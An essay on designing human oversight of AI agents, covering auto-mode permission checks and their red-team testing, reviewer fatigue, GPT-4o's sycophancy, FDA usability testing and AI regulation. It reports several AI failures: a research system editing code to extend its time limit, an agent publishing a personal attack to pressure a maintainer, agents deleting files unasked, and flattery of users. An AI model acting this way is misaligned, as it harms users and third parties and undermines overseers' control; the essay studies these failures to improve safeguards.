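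Ambiguous requests are a known weakness. According to the launch post, risky actions might get through when the user's intent is unclear. The treasurer's "pay Morris as usual" is one such request. A model can recognise that a payment is risky, but only the treasurer knows which Morris she meant, so it is worth interrupting her to ask.

Apollo Research's work on auto mode shows the full cycle of finding, change and retest. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic the ones that succeeded. Anthropic responded mainly by giving auto mode's check information it had lacked, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the revised check on attacks Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old check would have missed, but missed about 2% of those the old check would have caught.

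The overall fall in the miss rate, from 12% to 7%, includes attacks that Anthropic had studied while making the repair, so the unseen attacks are better evidence. If the check had originally missed 12% of those too, the repaired check would miss half of that 12% plus 2% of the attacks it used to catch, or about 8% in total, which is still an improvement. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so these figures are not miss rates for ordinary use. A repair can make the check miss attacks it used to catch, as happened with the 2%, so it is worth rerunning old tests after each one.

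Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to test whether hidden instructions could take over the agent. It tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts worked against the three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attempts worked against Anthropic's latest models with every permission check switched off. The models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, so the test could show little about what auto mode adds. Because the ten attempts at each scenario are also much alike, we can count the 72 scenarios instead, in which case the rule of three allows for a true success rate of up to about 4%.

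### Better checks or better supervisors

Mitchell and colleagues published their position paper in August 2026, the same month auto mode became the default. They don't discuss the new default and cite Anthropic's earlier post on auto mode only as evidence of approval fatigue, but they draw a different lesson from that fatigue. They argue that people approve without thinking partly because nobody designed the agent to help them think, and that builders should give the supervisor's needs as much weight as the agent's abilities.

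Some proposals change what reviewers do when making a decision. A reviewer might record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Others are meant to maintain people's skills. Reviewers would regularly do the work without AI, switch between tasks and take mandatory breaks. Their employer would plant known errors in the agent's output, and a reviewer who missed one would get a rest or more training. The employer would also prevent anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it.

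Mitchell and colleagues admit that tracking reviewers in this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike systems that keep them from relying too much on AI. Many of the proposals also need an employer to carry them out. The charity's treasurer has nobody to rotate with, so she would depend on whatever her agent's builder put on the screen.

The two sides agree on a good deal, and neither defends asking for approval before every command. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for anything that needs no judgement, and limits on what an agent may do alone, so that people can save their attention for the decisions that need it. Anthropic says that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who actually checks every action.

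They differ on what to do about careless reviewers. Anthropic measured how people respond to its existing prompts, found that they caught 13.6% of dangerous commands while auto mode caught 89%, and gave most of the job to the model. Mitchell and colleagues think design has helped cause carelessness and could help fix it. The four-prompt experiment showed that prompt design matters, but nobody has yet shown that a well-supported person does better than an automated check on the same actions, or adds much to it.

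They also differ over the long-term effects on people. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Users therefore get less practice at judging its actions, and the few prompts they still get after repeated blocks are likely to be hard. Mitchell and colleagues expect users to lose this skill, as Bainbridge expected of plant operators. Anthropic's experiment covered single sessions, so it can't test that prediction, and Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment.

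### An experiment to decide between them

A trial lasting a few months could settle much of this. Researchers would randomly assign programmers to work with auto mode alone or with auto mode and a supported review. In the supported review, the software would group related actions into a batch, show what they would change before they took effect, and occasionally plant an error. The batch is essential because auto mode never asks people about the actions that the check wrongly allows, so people can catch those actions only if the software shows them in some other way.

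One outcome to measure is the share of harmful actions that people catch after the check has missed them. In Anthropic's test, people refused six of the 116 commands that auto mode had allowed, or about 5%. If supported review raised this to 20%, a study would need about 73 people per group, each facing one such action, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, based on the earlier formula.

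The other outcome is how well both groups judge the same commands at the end of the trial, with the check turned off. If the people who had auto mode alone do worse, Mitchell and colleagues are right about skills, and the return to manual approval gives the hardest cases to people who are losing the ability to judge them. If the groups do equally well and the supported reviewers caught nothing extra, the review wasted their time, and builders should put that effort into the automated check.

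Some of the disagreement would remain whatever the result. An organisation may want staff who still understand the work in case the agent fails or its supplier withdraws it, even if their understanding doesn't reduce accidents in the meantime.

### Reviewing plans

Users reject plans far more often than single actions, but a plan protects them only if the agent keeps to it. The software can enforce this by letting the agent take actions an approved plan covers and making it ask before taking any others. This would also help with the agents in *Let the Agent Do It?* that stayed inside their permitted folders but did more than anyone had asked.

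For the charity, the plan could be a list of eight payments that the treasurer approves on Friday. The agent could then pay only those amounts to those accounts. This replaces eight prompts with one, but a payment to the wrong Morris is easier to miss in a list of eight, so the list should mark anything unusual, such as a supplier the charity hasn't paid before or an amount three times the normal one.

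An agent can let users edit an action as well as approve or refuse it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents can either ask the user for confirmation or hand the action back so that the user can change its details before it runs. With the second option, a treasurer who spots a wrong digit can correct it herself instead of refusing the action and explaining the mistake to the agent, which may then make another.

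### Showing consequences and ways back

The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* judged a request partly by what could go wrong and whether they could undo it. The study recommends that a permission prompt show whether and how the user can reverse the action, and that irreversible actions get a stronger warning or an extra confirmation. For the treasurer, "You can cancel this payment until 6 pm tomorrow" is more useful than the name of the payment system.

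The software should take its description of a payment from the bank's records, not from the agent, because an attacker who controls the agent also controls how it describes the payment. The *Singapore Consensus* cites Google DeepMind work on possible attacks that present reviewers with harmless-looking summaries.

Showing more information doesn't necessarily help. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one quiz question about the birthplaces of American presidents. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 42% of respondents said they sometimes skip an agent's reasoning or stop reading it early because of time, fatigue or overload. Yet 58% wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done. These answers are compatible because people need a full record to investigate a problem later, but a short, relevant cue to make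 a decision now.

In the laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, a researcher looked first at a plot of a fly's left and right front legs, which should move alternately when it walks. If the two lines didn't alternate, something earlier in the analysis had gone wrong. A design team can look for similar cues to errors by watching experts. An experienced bookkeeper, for example, might start by checking whether the account number matches the one on the last invoice. These cues can't catch every error. In the same laboratory, an agent could shift every label by one video frame and the plot would still look plausible.

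### Refusing an action or an approach

A user who refuses to allow a command may object only to that command, in which case the agent is right to look for another way to get the result, or may not want the result at all. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends letting users say which they mean, for example by forbidding an agent to read a file of passwords or forbidding it to try anything that requires a password.

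A prompt could offer "not this way" and "not at all" as separate buttons. The software would then have to enforce the second one, because agents sometimes try to get around limits. Passi and Singh describe a 2024 system from Sakana AI, built to automate scientific research. When its experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. If the treasurer says that Morris should get nothing until she has spoken to him, the software has to block every payment to Morris by any method, and the agent must not be able to edit that block.

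Repeated approvals need the same care, because an agent that learns to stop asking after ten of them may be relying on the approvals the user paid least attention to. A safer agent could ask the user whether to stop requesting approval, and show exactly which actions it would then take without asking.

### What GitLab learned from its users

GitLab's *Building trust in agentic tools* (2026) reports on research with 13 people who use agents at companies of different sizes. GitLab sells software for building and running programs, including agents. GitLab concluded that trust grows through many small good experiences, and that a single serious failure can erase weeks of it. Its advice overlaps with the other studies' recommendations. Agents should ask before critical changes, let users undo the agents' actions, report progress and leave a traceable record. Users should also be able to set how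 much freedom an agent has for each type of action.

GitLab studied what makes people willing to rely on an agent, but it did not report any measure of whether these features prevented harm. The features that other studies also support, such as rollback, plausibly improve safety, and a seeded test could confirm this. But GitLab also recommends that agents learn users' routines and predict their next tasks. This would lead an agent to do things nobody had asked for, so a team that adopts the idea should test for overreach.

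GitLab also recommends that agents remember preferences, since its participants were tired of repeating themselves. Whether that is safe depends on what the agent remembers. It can usefully remember that a developer likes short function names, but if it remembers that she approved one deletion and treats this as permission for the next, it makes the same mistake about consent that auto mode's check still makes.

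## When what users want makes an agent less safe

GitLab's participants reasonably wanted an agent that remembers their preferences, and a company that sells agents has good reason to give users what they want, because satisfied users keep paying. So research on users' experience can end up serving sales if a team asks which of two versions people prefer and releases that one without asking what else changed.

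For many features this does no damage, but it goes wrong when the harm is rare, comes late or falls on somebody else. Suppose the builder of the charity's agent runs a one-month trial of dropping the question about new account numbers, in which 1,000 charities keep the question and another 1,000 lose it. If a charity receives a forged invoice about once in two years, each group receives about 42 during the trial. If two-thirds of treasurers approve a forged number when the agent asks, 28 charities with the question pay a fraudster, compared with all 42 without it. Most of them will find out only when the real supplier complains, perhaps six weeks later, after the trial has ended, so the builder sees only that treasurers without the question finished sooner and gave the agent higher ratings.

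Builders may not look much further, since those at IBM ranked risks largely by their effect on the product. One told Lee and colleagues that the risk of an agent exploiting its users' trust was "much longer along the road map, not right now."

Safety researchers should still consider what users like, because people will turn off a safeguard that irritates them enough. In one report collected for *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

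### The update that users preferred

The best-documented case of user approval misleading a developer involves a chat model, not an agent. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The danger came from what the model told people, and it had no access to a bank account or mailbox.

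OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared within days and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explained how that feedback had entered training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a set of weighted reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

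Adding a signal can lead a model to favor flattery over honesty. In an invented example, someone describes a poor business plan, and the model can answer honestly or with flattery. The main signal scores the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while the signal from users' thumbs scores them 0.5 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.2 on the thumbs, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. With a weight of 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The order switches at a weight of one-third, even if nobody intends it. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which looked good alone, had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

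Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, though none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. People also liked the update in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares them with the rest. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new model said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the other results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

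*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a fuller account of that decision, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees said that users in the trial preferred this version and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too eager to keep people talking and praised them extravagantly. Three employees said that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, but OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Both could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. In that case, whoever made the decision may not have had the warning in a usable form.

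The trial could not have settled whether the testers were right to worry anyway. If people enjoy flattery, a flattering version will win whether or not it harms them. The number of people in serious trouble is also too small to show up in the results. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users, or about seven in 10,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. If a new version doubled that to 14, chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size in a trial with 10,000 users on each version. The gap would also be visible only if someone was counting these cases.

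Even the number of people who return each day can mislead a team about how its users are doing. In 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used it most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Troubled people may use it more, so the study does not show that heavy use caused the trouble, but a team still cannot take frequent use as a sign that people are well.

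Users outside the trial complained at once. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions two days after the rollout finished, and the next day began restoring the previous version. It also promised several changes:

- It would treat behaviour such as deception or an unsuitable personality as a reason to block a release, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to those it runs before each release.
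- It would give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.
- It would give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback.

The first of these addresses the actual mistake, though OpenAI did not say who would do the blocking. The last is weaker, because someone who depends on a flattering chatbot may stay satisfied with it for a long time.

The commercial pressure remained. OpenAI released GPT-5, a less flattering model, in August 2025, and some users found it cold. According to four employees, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

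### Two agents in 2026

Anthropic made a comparable mistake with Claude Code, though it affected quality and not safety. In March 2026 it lowered the default amount of reasoning the agent does before it acts, because some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In its internal tests, the lower setting had given slightly worse results with much less delay. Users then complained that the agent had become less intelligent, and after five weeks Anthropic restored the old default and called the change "the wrong tradeoff". According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, most users kept the lower setting even after Anthropic made it easier to see and change. A researcher with only the logs might have concluded that they were content, but people may also keep a default because they haven't noticed it or because they assume that the builder knows best.

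The second case did involve harm, but it is less closely connected to what users want. OpenAI had relied on extra cautionary instructions to stop its models overwriting people's work. For GPT-5.6, it tried to train the model to be cautious without those instructions, so that it could work more independently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) reports that in coding tasks the model went beyond the user's intent more often than its predecessor, though still rarely.

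Within a week, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reported deleted files. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a developer whose agent finished the job correctly, then began a clean-up he hadn't asked for and deleted files from his home directory. He had backups. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on Codex, explaining that the model had tried to redefine the setting that holds the home directory's location and had deleted the directory itself by mistake. This happened most often when people gave the agent full access, with no sandbox and no automated review.

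Sottiaux did not attribute the deletions to user ratings, so this case differs from GPT-4o's. In both cases, though, people got something they wanted without the protection they needed. Here, they wanted an agent that doesn't stop to ask. According to it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure*, OpenAI's planned response included revised instructions and stronger guidance on permission settings. Guidance on settings is a warning, the weakest response a team can choose, and the people who most need it have already decided that they don't want interruptions.

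### Speed against review

The charity's treasurer would like one button that pays everything. On a Friday evening with eight invoices waiting, she would rate an agent with that button above one that makes her review the payments, even if the review would show her one going to the wrong Morris. If the builder follows her ratings, the review will get a little shorter with each release.

Better engineering can ease this conflict. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* also describes YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It interrupts the user only when something tries to reach a sensitive file. In 112 routine tasks, agents performed as well as with ordinary permission prompts, and users had fewer questions to answer. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still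 reject the changes in the other three.

For the charity, the builder could queue each evening's payments and release them the next afternoon, so the treasurer gets her button and still has time to notice a mistake. But a queue only postpones the review, which can become another thing to click through. It also doesn't help with actions that take effect immediately, such as sending an email or reading a secret.

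### Convenience against somebody else's data

The treasurer wants to thank 200 donors before Christmas. She asks the agent to upload the donor list, with addresses and amounts, to a free website that prints labels. It takes two minutes and she is delighted. But the list belongs to the charity, and the donors gave their addresses to the charity, not to a label company. She may never learn what the website did with them, so what she tells a researcher about her satisfaction will not reflect the donors' loss of privacy.

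The same thing can happen to a company whose employee pastes a client's contract into a personal account because it is quicker. Limiting the agent to what its user may see, as some of the IBM builders did, doesn't help here, because the treasurer is allowed to see the list and the problem is where it goes. Another builder at IBM addressed this problem with an agent that could read a sales database and search the web with Google, but would never use the two together, because Google wasn't approved to receive the confidential data.

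Other builders masked personal details or replaced them with dummy data before an agent used them. These controls can hide information that users need. The builder of a banking agent pointed out that a customer may need the transaction number that a filter would hide, and the treasurer can't print labels from masked addresses. She needs a label service that the charity has approved, and if the builder only makes the agent refuse, she will probably do the upload herself.

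### A user's wish against a third party

Some people have promised the charity money and not yet paid. The treasurer tells the agent to send them personal reminders. The agent can read the whole mailbox, including one donor's letter about an illness, so it mentions the illness when it asks that donor for the promised £50. If the donor pays, the message has worked by the treasurer's measure.

A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts, rejected code that an OpenClaw agent had submitted. According to Anthropic (2026), the agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. Whatever the agent's owner wanted, the volunteer had not chosen to deal with the agent, and a survey of OpenClaw's users would not have included him.

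This conflict differs from the others because the person who chooses the risk may not be the one who bears it. In 2020, OpenAI's staff disagreed about Replika, an app whose users became attached to artificial companions built on OpenAI's technology. Some employees thought it too risky, while others replied that adults should be free to do as they like. That reply is strong when people choose risks for themselves, but much weaker when the treasurer makes the choice and the donor receives the email.

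### Consultation after the decision

If preferences can mislead, one answer is to consult people properly instead of counting clicks. A common way this fails is what critics call participation-washing, which means consulting people about a decision that is already made, or only about its least important parts, and then presenting the consultation as their consent.

Suppose a builder has promised investors that its agent will pay new suppliers without asking. The builder then invites six treasurers to a workshop, where they choose the wording of the weekly summary, and announces an agent "designed with charities". Their input may well have improved the summary, but they had no say on the dangerous feature, and their participation now helps to sell it. A trial can work the same way without anyone planning it. ChatGPT's users compared answers, and OpenAI used their preferences as a reason to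 release a model, though nobody had asked how it affected them.

In its earlier explanation of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it was exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behaviour. To judge an effort like this, outsiders need to know which decisions the feedback can change, who has to respond to it, and what happens if it is unwelcome.

Users do sometimes change decisions. Their complaints led to the reversal of the cut in Claude Code's reasoning, and complaints from builders led Epperson and colleagues to add a reset feature to their debugger. In both cases the product depended on the people consulted, who were customers or experts. Donors and suppliers don't have that leverage, so consulting them is likely to change less. The builder therefore has to decide beforehand which actions their objections can stop.

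A consultation is more useful if the builder publishes which decisions were still open when it began, what objections people raised, and what the builder changed or refused to change as a result. This makes it easier to spot a consultation that had little influence, though a company could still list only trivial choices as open. Some decisions should be settled before anyone is consulted, and it is better to tell participants which ones. If the bank requires a 24-hour hold, there is no point in asking treasurers to vote on it.

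### Measuring harm apart from satisfaction

A single score that mixes approval with safety lets a gain in one hide a loss in the other. OpenAI tests whether its coding models destroy a user's existing work, and publishes one score for avoiding the damage and another for avoiding it while also finishing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, did slightly worse than its predecessor on the first and equally well on the second. In a hypothetical case, an old model avoids damage in 95 of 100 tasks and finishes 80 of those, while a new one avoids it in 92 and also finishes 80. Both get a combined score of 80, but the new model damaged users' work eight times instead of five.

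The builder of the payment agent should therefore track at least two figures separately, such as the treasurers' rating and the share of forged account numbers that get through when testers plant them. The builder should set a limit on that share before looking at the rating.

OpenAI now estimates some harms without asking users. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model regenerate the final reply in each, and used software to count the replies that broke OpenAI's rules. This let it forecast rates as low as a few per 100,000 replies. When it checked the method on the previous model, the forecasts typically differed from the real rates by a factor of about 1.2. That would be accurate enough to detect a difference like 7 versus 14 in 10,000 before release. But regenerating one reply cannot reveal harm that builds up over weeks, and the software will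 miss any harm it wasn't set up to detect. Testing an agent this way would also require a copy of the bank and the mailbox as they were at the time.

### Limits that ratings cannot move

Some safeguards should not depend on whether users like them. In the charity's agent, these might be the hold on payments to new accounts and a ban on using letters about health in any message. The builder would write them down before the trial and would never relax them to get a better rating. Evidence about harm could justify relaxing one, for instance if a seeded test showed that the hold caught nothing that the bank's own check had missed.

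OpenAI describes something similar for agents that operate a computer. It trains the model to follow both OpenAI's own policy on confirming high-risk actions and a policy that each builder can adjust. This division makes sense because a builder can reduce interruptions without removing the most important confirmations. But a model trained to ask can still fail to do so, which is why the bank's software should enforce the charity's hold.

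Fixed limits have drawbacks too. People usually choose them with little evidence, and a badly chosen limit will push users into a workaround that nobody monitors. A treasurer who can't get an urgent payment through the agent will log in to the bank and make it by hand. The builder should count how often that happens and treat a rising number as a fault in the limit.

### Asking people who did not choose the agent

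The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, Lee and colleagues' study at IBM and Yan's simulated day drew on people who use, build or supervise agents. To learn about the donor, a researcher has to recruit donors. For example, a researcher could show 15 donors and 15 suppliers a week of messages and payments from a simulated agent and ask what they would object to, what they would want to know beforehand, and how they would complain. The last question often matters most, because a supplier who doesn't know that an agent handles the invoices will email her complaint to the same mailbox that the agent reads.

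Third parties' interests can also conflict with safety. Suppliers want their money quickly and may dislike the 24-hour hold. The hold affects fraudsters too, but researchers don't need to consult them. It is also hard to recruit donors without revealing who gives to the charity, so a researcher may have to use invented letters and people who give to other charities. And a study only informs the builder. Unless somebody has a duty to act on the donors' objections, the treasurer's ratings will outweigh them, just as the A/B test outweighed the expert testers' judgment.

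### Who can stop a release

OpenAI has committed to blocking releases on qualitative evidence. In practice, it is hard to decide when a tester's unease should outweigh a good trial. Suppose one update in 20 has a serious fault, and that expert testers say something is off about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. They would flag about 23% of all updates, and about 17% of those warnings would be right. A flagged update would therefore be more than three times as likely to have a serious fault as the average update. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. At that pace, holding each flagged update for a week would mean roughly one delay a year.

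If users prefer the new version in 50% of trials when an update is sound, and in 80% when its fault is flattery, a win in the users' trial should raise the estimated chance of a fault from 17% to 25%. OpenAI treated the win as a reason to set the warning aside, but on these figures it made the warning more credible. Although the numbers are invented, the reasoning applies whenever the suspected fault is something people enjoy.

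A team can turn this into a procedure:

1. Before the trial, the team lists the faults that the trial could reveal and those it could not.
2. A tester who feels uneasy attaches examples, so that "it feels off" comes with conversations or actions that others can read.
3. If the trial could not have revealed the suspected fault, its result does not count against the warning, and the release waits while somebody builds a test that could.
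4. One named person decides, and writes down the reason for releasing or waiting.
5. A month after every release that went ahead despite a warning, the team checks whether the tester was right.

The last step replaces the invented figures with real ones. If a tester's warnings never prove justified, the team has reason to give them less weight.

For the charity's agent, the decision could fall to Janet Pugh, who is already responsible for the hazard of forged account numbers and can delay a release. Her pay shouldn't depend on how many charities sign up. Colleagues with a launch date will still pressure her, and the company can overrule or replace her, though written reasons make that harder to do quietly. Testers can also make the opposite mistake and not object to a fault that they, as insiders, no longer notice.

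A company can pause an agent much more easily before customers depend on it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model trained to work for long periods and saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of whole runs, and then restored access for a limited group.

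## Judging whether the research was done well

A company's staff can pause an agent because they see what goes wrong. A buyer, an auditor or a regulator mostly sees what the company writes down. The charity's trustees, for instance, might get one line from the builder saying it has "tested the approval screen with users". In medical devices, where user research has long been part of the safety evidence, a claim like that comes with extensive documentation.

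### How makers of medical devices test with users

A company that wants to sell an infusion pump in the United States may have to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that nurses can use it without dangerous mistakes. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommends ways to do this, but companies may propose another method.

The company first lists everything a user does with the device and identifies the critical tasks, which could seriously harm the patient or user if done wrongly or not at all. It chooses them by the severity of the harm, because the probability of a use error is very hard to estimate and researchers discover many errors only by watching people use the device.

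While the design is still changing, the company runs formative evaluations, which are early studies meant to find problems. Participants may be employees, may use a mock-up, and may think aloud. The company revises the design and tests it again until it has a final version.

It then runs a validation test on that version. Participants perform every critical task in realistic conditions, and the rules are stricter:

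- At least 15 people take part from each distinct group of users, so nurses and patients' relatives would make 30.
- The company's employees can't take part, except in rare cases where every user is an employee.
- Nobody thinks aloud or gets a hint to read the manual.
- If real users would get training, participants get the same training, and then some time passes before the test, because people forget.

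Afterwards, a researcher interviews each participant about every error and close call, which is a mistake the participant corrected before it could do harm. The FDA gives a hypothetical example in which three people start to flush a pump's tubing while it is still connected to the patient. Two others do it correctly but mention that the screen confused them. The company redesigns the screen using suggestions from all five and tests again.

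FDA wants to know the cause of each serious error and whether a better design could remove it; there is no pass mark. A company can't answer by promising to fix the fault in a later version, or by announcing extra training without data showing that it works. If some risk remains, the company has to show that it can't practicably reduce the risk further and that the benefits outweigh it.

The minimum of 15 comes from Faulkner's study, in which random groups of that size found at least 90% of the known problems. It is a practical minimum for finding faults, but it doesn't establish that an agent is safe. By the earlier formulas, 15 people have only a 54% chance of revealing a problem that affects one user in 20. If all 15 succeed at a task, as many as 18% of users might still fail at it.

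FDA revised the guidance on 3 August 2026. According to Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, FDA lists three changes: new definitions, a rewritten section on documentation, and the removal of a sample report. The minimum of 15 isn't among them. *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), from another consultancy, Emergo by UL, likewise describes the core expectations as unchanged.

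### What carries over to agents

The most useful practice to borrow is separating formative studies, which look for problems early, from the final test of whether a design works. Most research on agents is formative. Twelve of the 17 programmers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews worked for the researchers' employer, and the developers whom Kumar and colleagues watched were thinking aloud. Both conditions are acceptable in a study meant to find problems, but they become flaws if a builder cites such a study as proof that its approval screen works.

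The idea of critical tasks carries over too. For the charity's treasurer, these would include checking a new account number, noticing an alert, cancelling a payment within 24 hours and stopping the agent from her phone. Reading the Friday summary would be critical if nothing else would reveal a wrong payment. A builder that can't list these tasks has probably not decided what it is relying on her to do.

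The FDA approach needs changing for agents. A pump does a fixed set of things, but a person can ask an agent for almost anything, so nobody can list every task. The builder can still list the actions the agent's tools permit, such as paying, sending, deleting and reading, and test people on the harmful versions of each. FDA's definition of a critical task covers harm to the patient or user, but for an agent it has to include harm to donors, suppliers and anyone else the actions reach.

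The third concerns what FDA calls abnormal use, deliberate misuse that a company couldn't reasonably prevent through design. Users started a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with every safety check switched off. Behaviour that common is ordinary use, so the research has to cover it, and a maker of agents shouldn't classify it as abnormal.

### When the model changes behind the same screen

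FDA's validation test assumes a final design, but an agent's design rarely stays final for long. In May 2026 FDA published a companion guidance on how much human factors evidence a company should submit, which took effect on 1 August. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical*, explains its three categories. A modified device needs only a conclusion and a short summary if its interface, users, uses, surroundings, training and labelling all stay the same. If any of these changes without affecting a critical task, the company explains why it isn't submitting a test. A full report with validation data is needed when a critical task is new or affected, unless the device's history, simplicity or existing safeguards make new data unnecessary.

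FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public meeting in July, includes two examples. In one, a company improves the algorithm that spots lesions in the gut but doesn't change the screen, and the change goes in the lightest category. In the other, a company replaces an infusion pump's monochrome display with a colour touchscreen and has to submit a new validation test.

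For an agent, the first example is the dangerous one to copy. If the builder of the charity's agent installs a new model and leaves the approval screen unchanged, the treasurer may look less carefully because she sees fewer mistakes. The mistakes that remain may look different from those she has learned to spot. If the model writes the explanations on her screen, they may also be more persuasive. A better lesion detector could have some of these effects on a doctor, but an agent's model usually has much more influence over what the user reads and when the agent asks her anything.

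FDA staff also pointed out that the categories determine only what a company submits, not whether it must validate its design. A buyer could likewise accept a short summary from a builder after a small update, as long as the full records exist.

Rerunning every study after every update would be slow, and the delay could do harm by keeping a worse model in use. In the invented example near the start, people caught 36% of the agent's errors. If a new model makes at least 36% fewer errors, of the same kinds and severity, harms won't rise even if people catch none of them. The builder could then release the model first and test people afterwards. If the improvement is smaller, or the model makes new kinds of error, harms could rise, so the builder should test people before releasing it widely.

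The study to repeat depends on what changed:

| What changed | What the builder should repeat |
|---|---|
| The model, with no change in the prompts people see | Tests of the model; a seeded test as well if its errors look different |
| The wording or timing of permission prompts | The seeded test, with new participants |
| A new tool, such as the power to add suppliers | The bow-tie diagram first, then a seeded test of the new action |
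| A default setting, such as automatic approval | Usage records before and after, and a test of the default as most people will have it |
| A new group of users | Interviews and a seeded test with that group |

As a quick check on the first row, the builder can run the old seeded cases through the new model and compare the resulting prompts with those the earlier participants saw. If the wording has changed, the earlier results no longer describe the product.

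Published studies go out of date in the same way. Kumar and colleagues' count of unrequested actions is of little use for judging current agents. But one developer in their study was afraid to interrupt a run because they didn't know what stopping would do, and many developers may still have that fear. Findings about a model's error rate tend to go out of date quickly, while findings about what people can see or understand hold until somebody changes the design. Bainbridge's 1983 remarks on human attention still hold.

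### What AI rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed legal requirements. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The provider must consider the knowledge, experience, education and training it can expect the deployer to have, and the setting in which people will probably use the system. It must also test the system before release against measures and thresholds set beforehand. The Act's order of preference is similar to the list of responses given earlier, with safer design first and information and training last.

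Article 14 covers human oversight. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, override it, stop it safely and stay aware of automation bias.

Neither article explicitly requires the provider to run a study with users, so a provider might try to satisfy the point about automation bias with a paragraph in a training manual. But knowing about a bias does little to prevent it. In the eye-tracking study by Khojah and colleagues, people who believed they had reviewed code more thoroughly were reading it in much the same way. A reviewer should ask for evidence of what overseers catch, as well as evidence that they were warned about the bias.

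These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as sorting job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. An agent that pays a small charity's invoices would probably not be high-risk, so the trustees can't rely on the Act for the evidence.

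The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. It calls for organisations to give users and affected communities a way to report problems and contest outcomes, and to build that feedback into their evaluations of the system. It also calls for evaluations that involve people to be representative of the relevant population. A feedback form meets only part of this. A reviewer can ask how many reports came from people who don't use the agent, and which evaluation measures changed because of a report.

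The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, IMDA, is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents. It recommends regular audits of whether human oversight still works. The June update adds monitoring of how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. Those figures are easy to collect and can reveal a reviewer who answers everything in two seconds. But they can't establish whether the overrides were right, as the example of the two reviewers with a 97% approval rate showed, so an audit also needs planted errors.

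IMDA also has advice on OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email. It recommends enforcing human approval in the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a written instruction. Before deployment, the organisation should attempt forbidden actions to confirm that the restrictions hold. A buyer can run this test without the builder's help.

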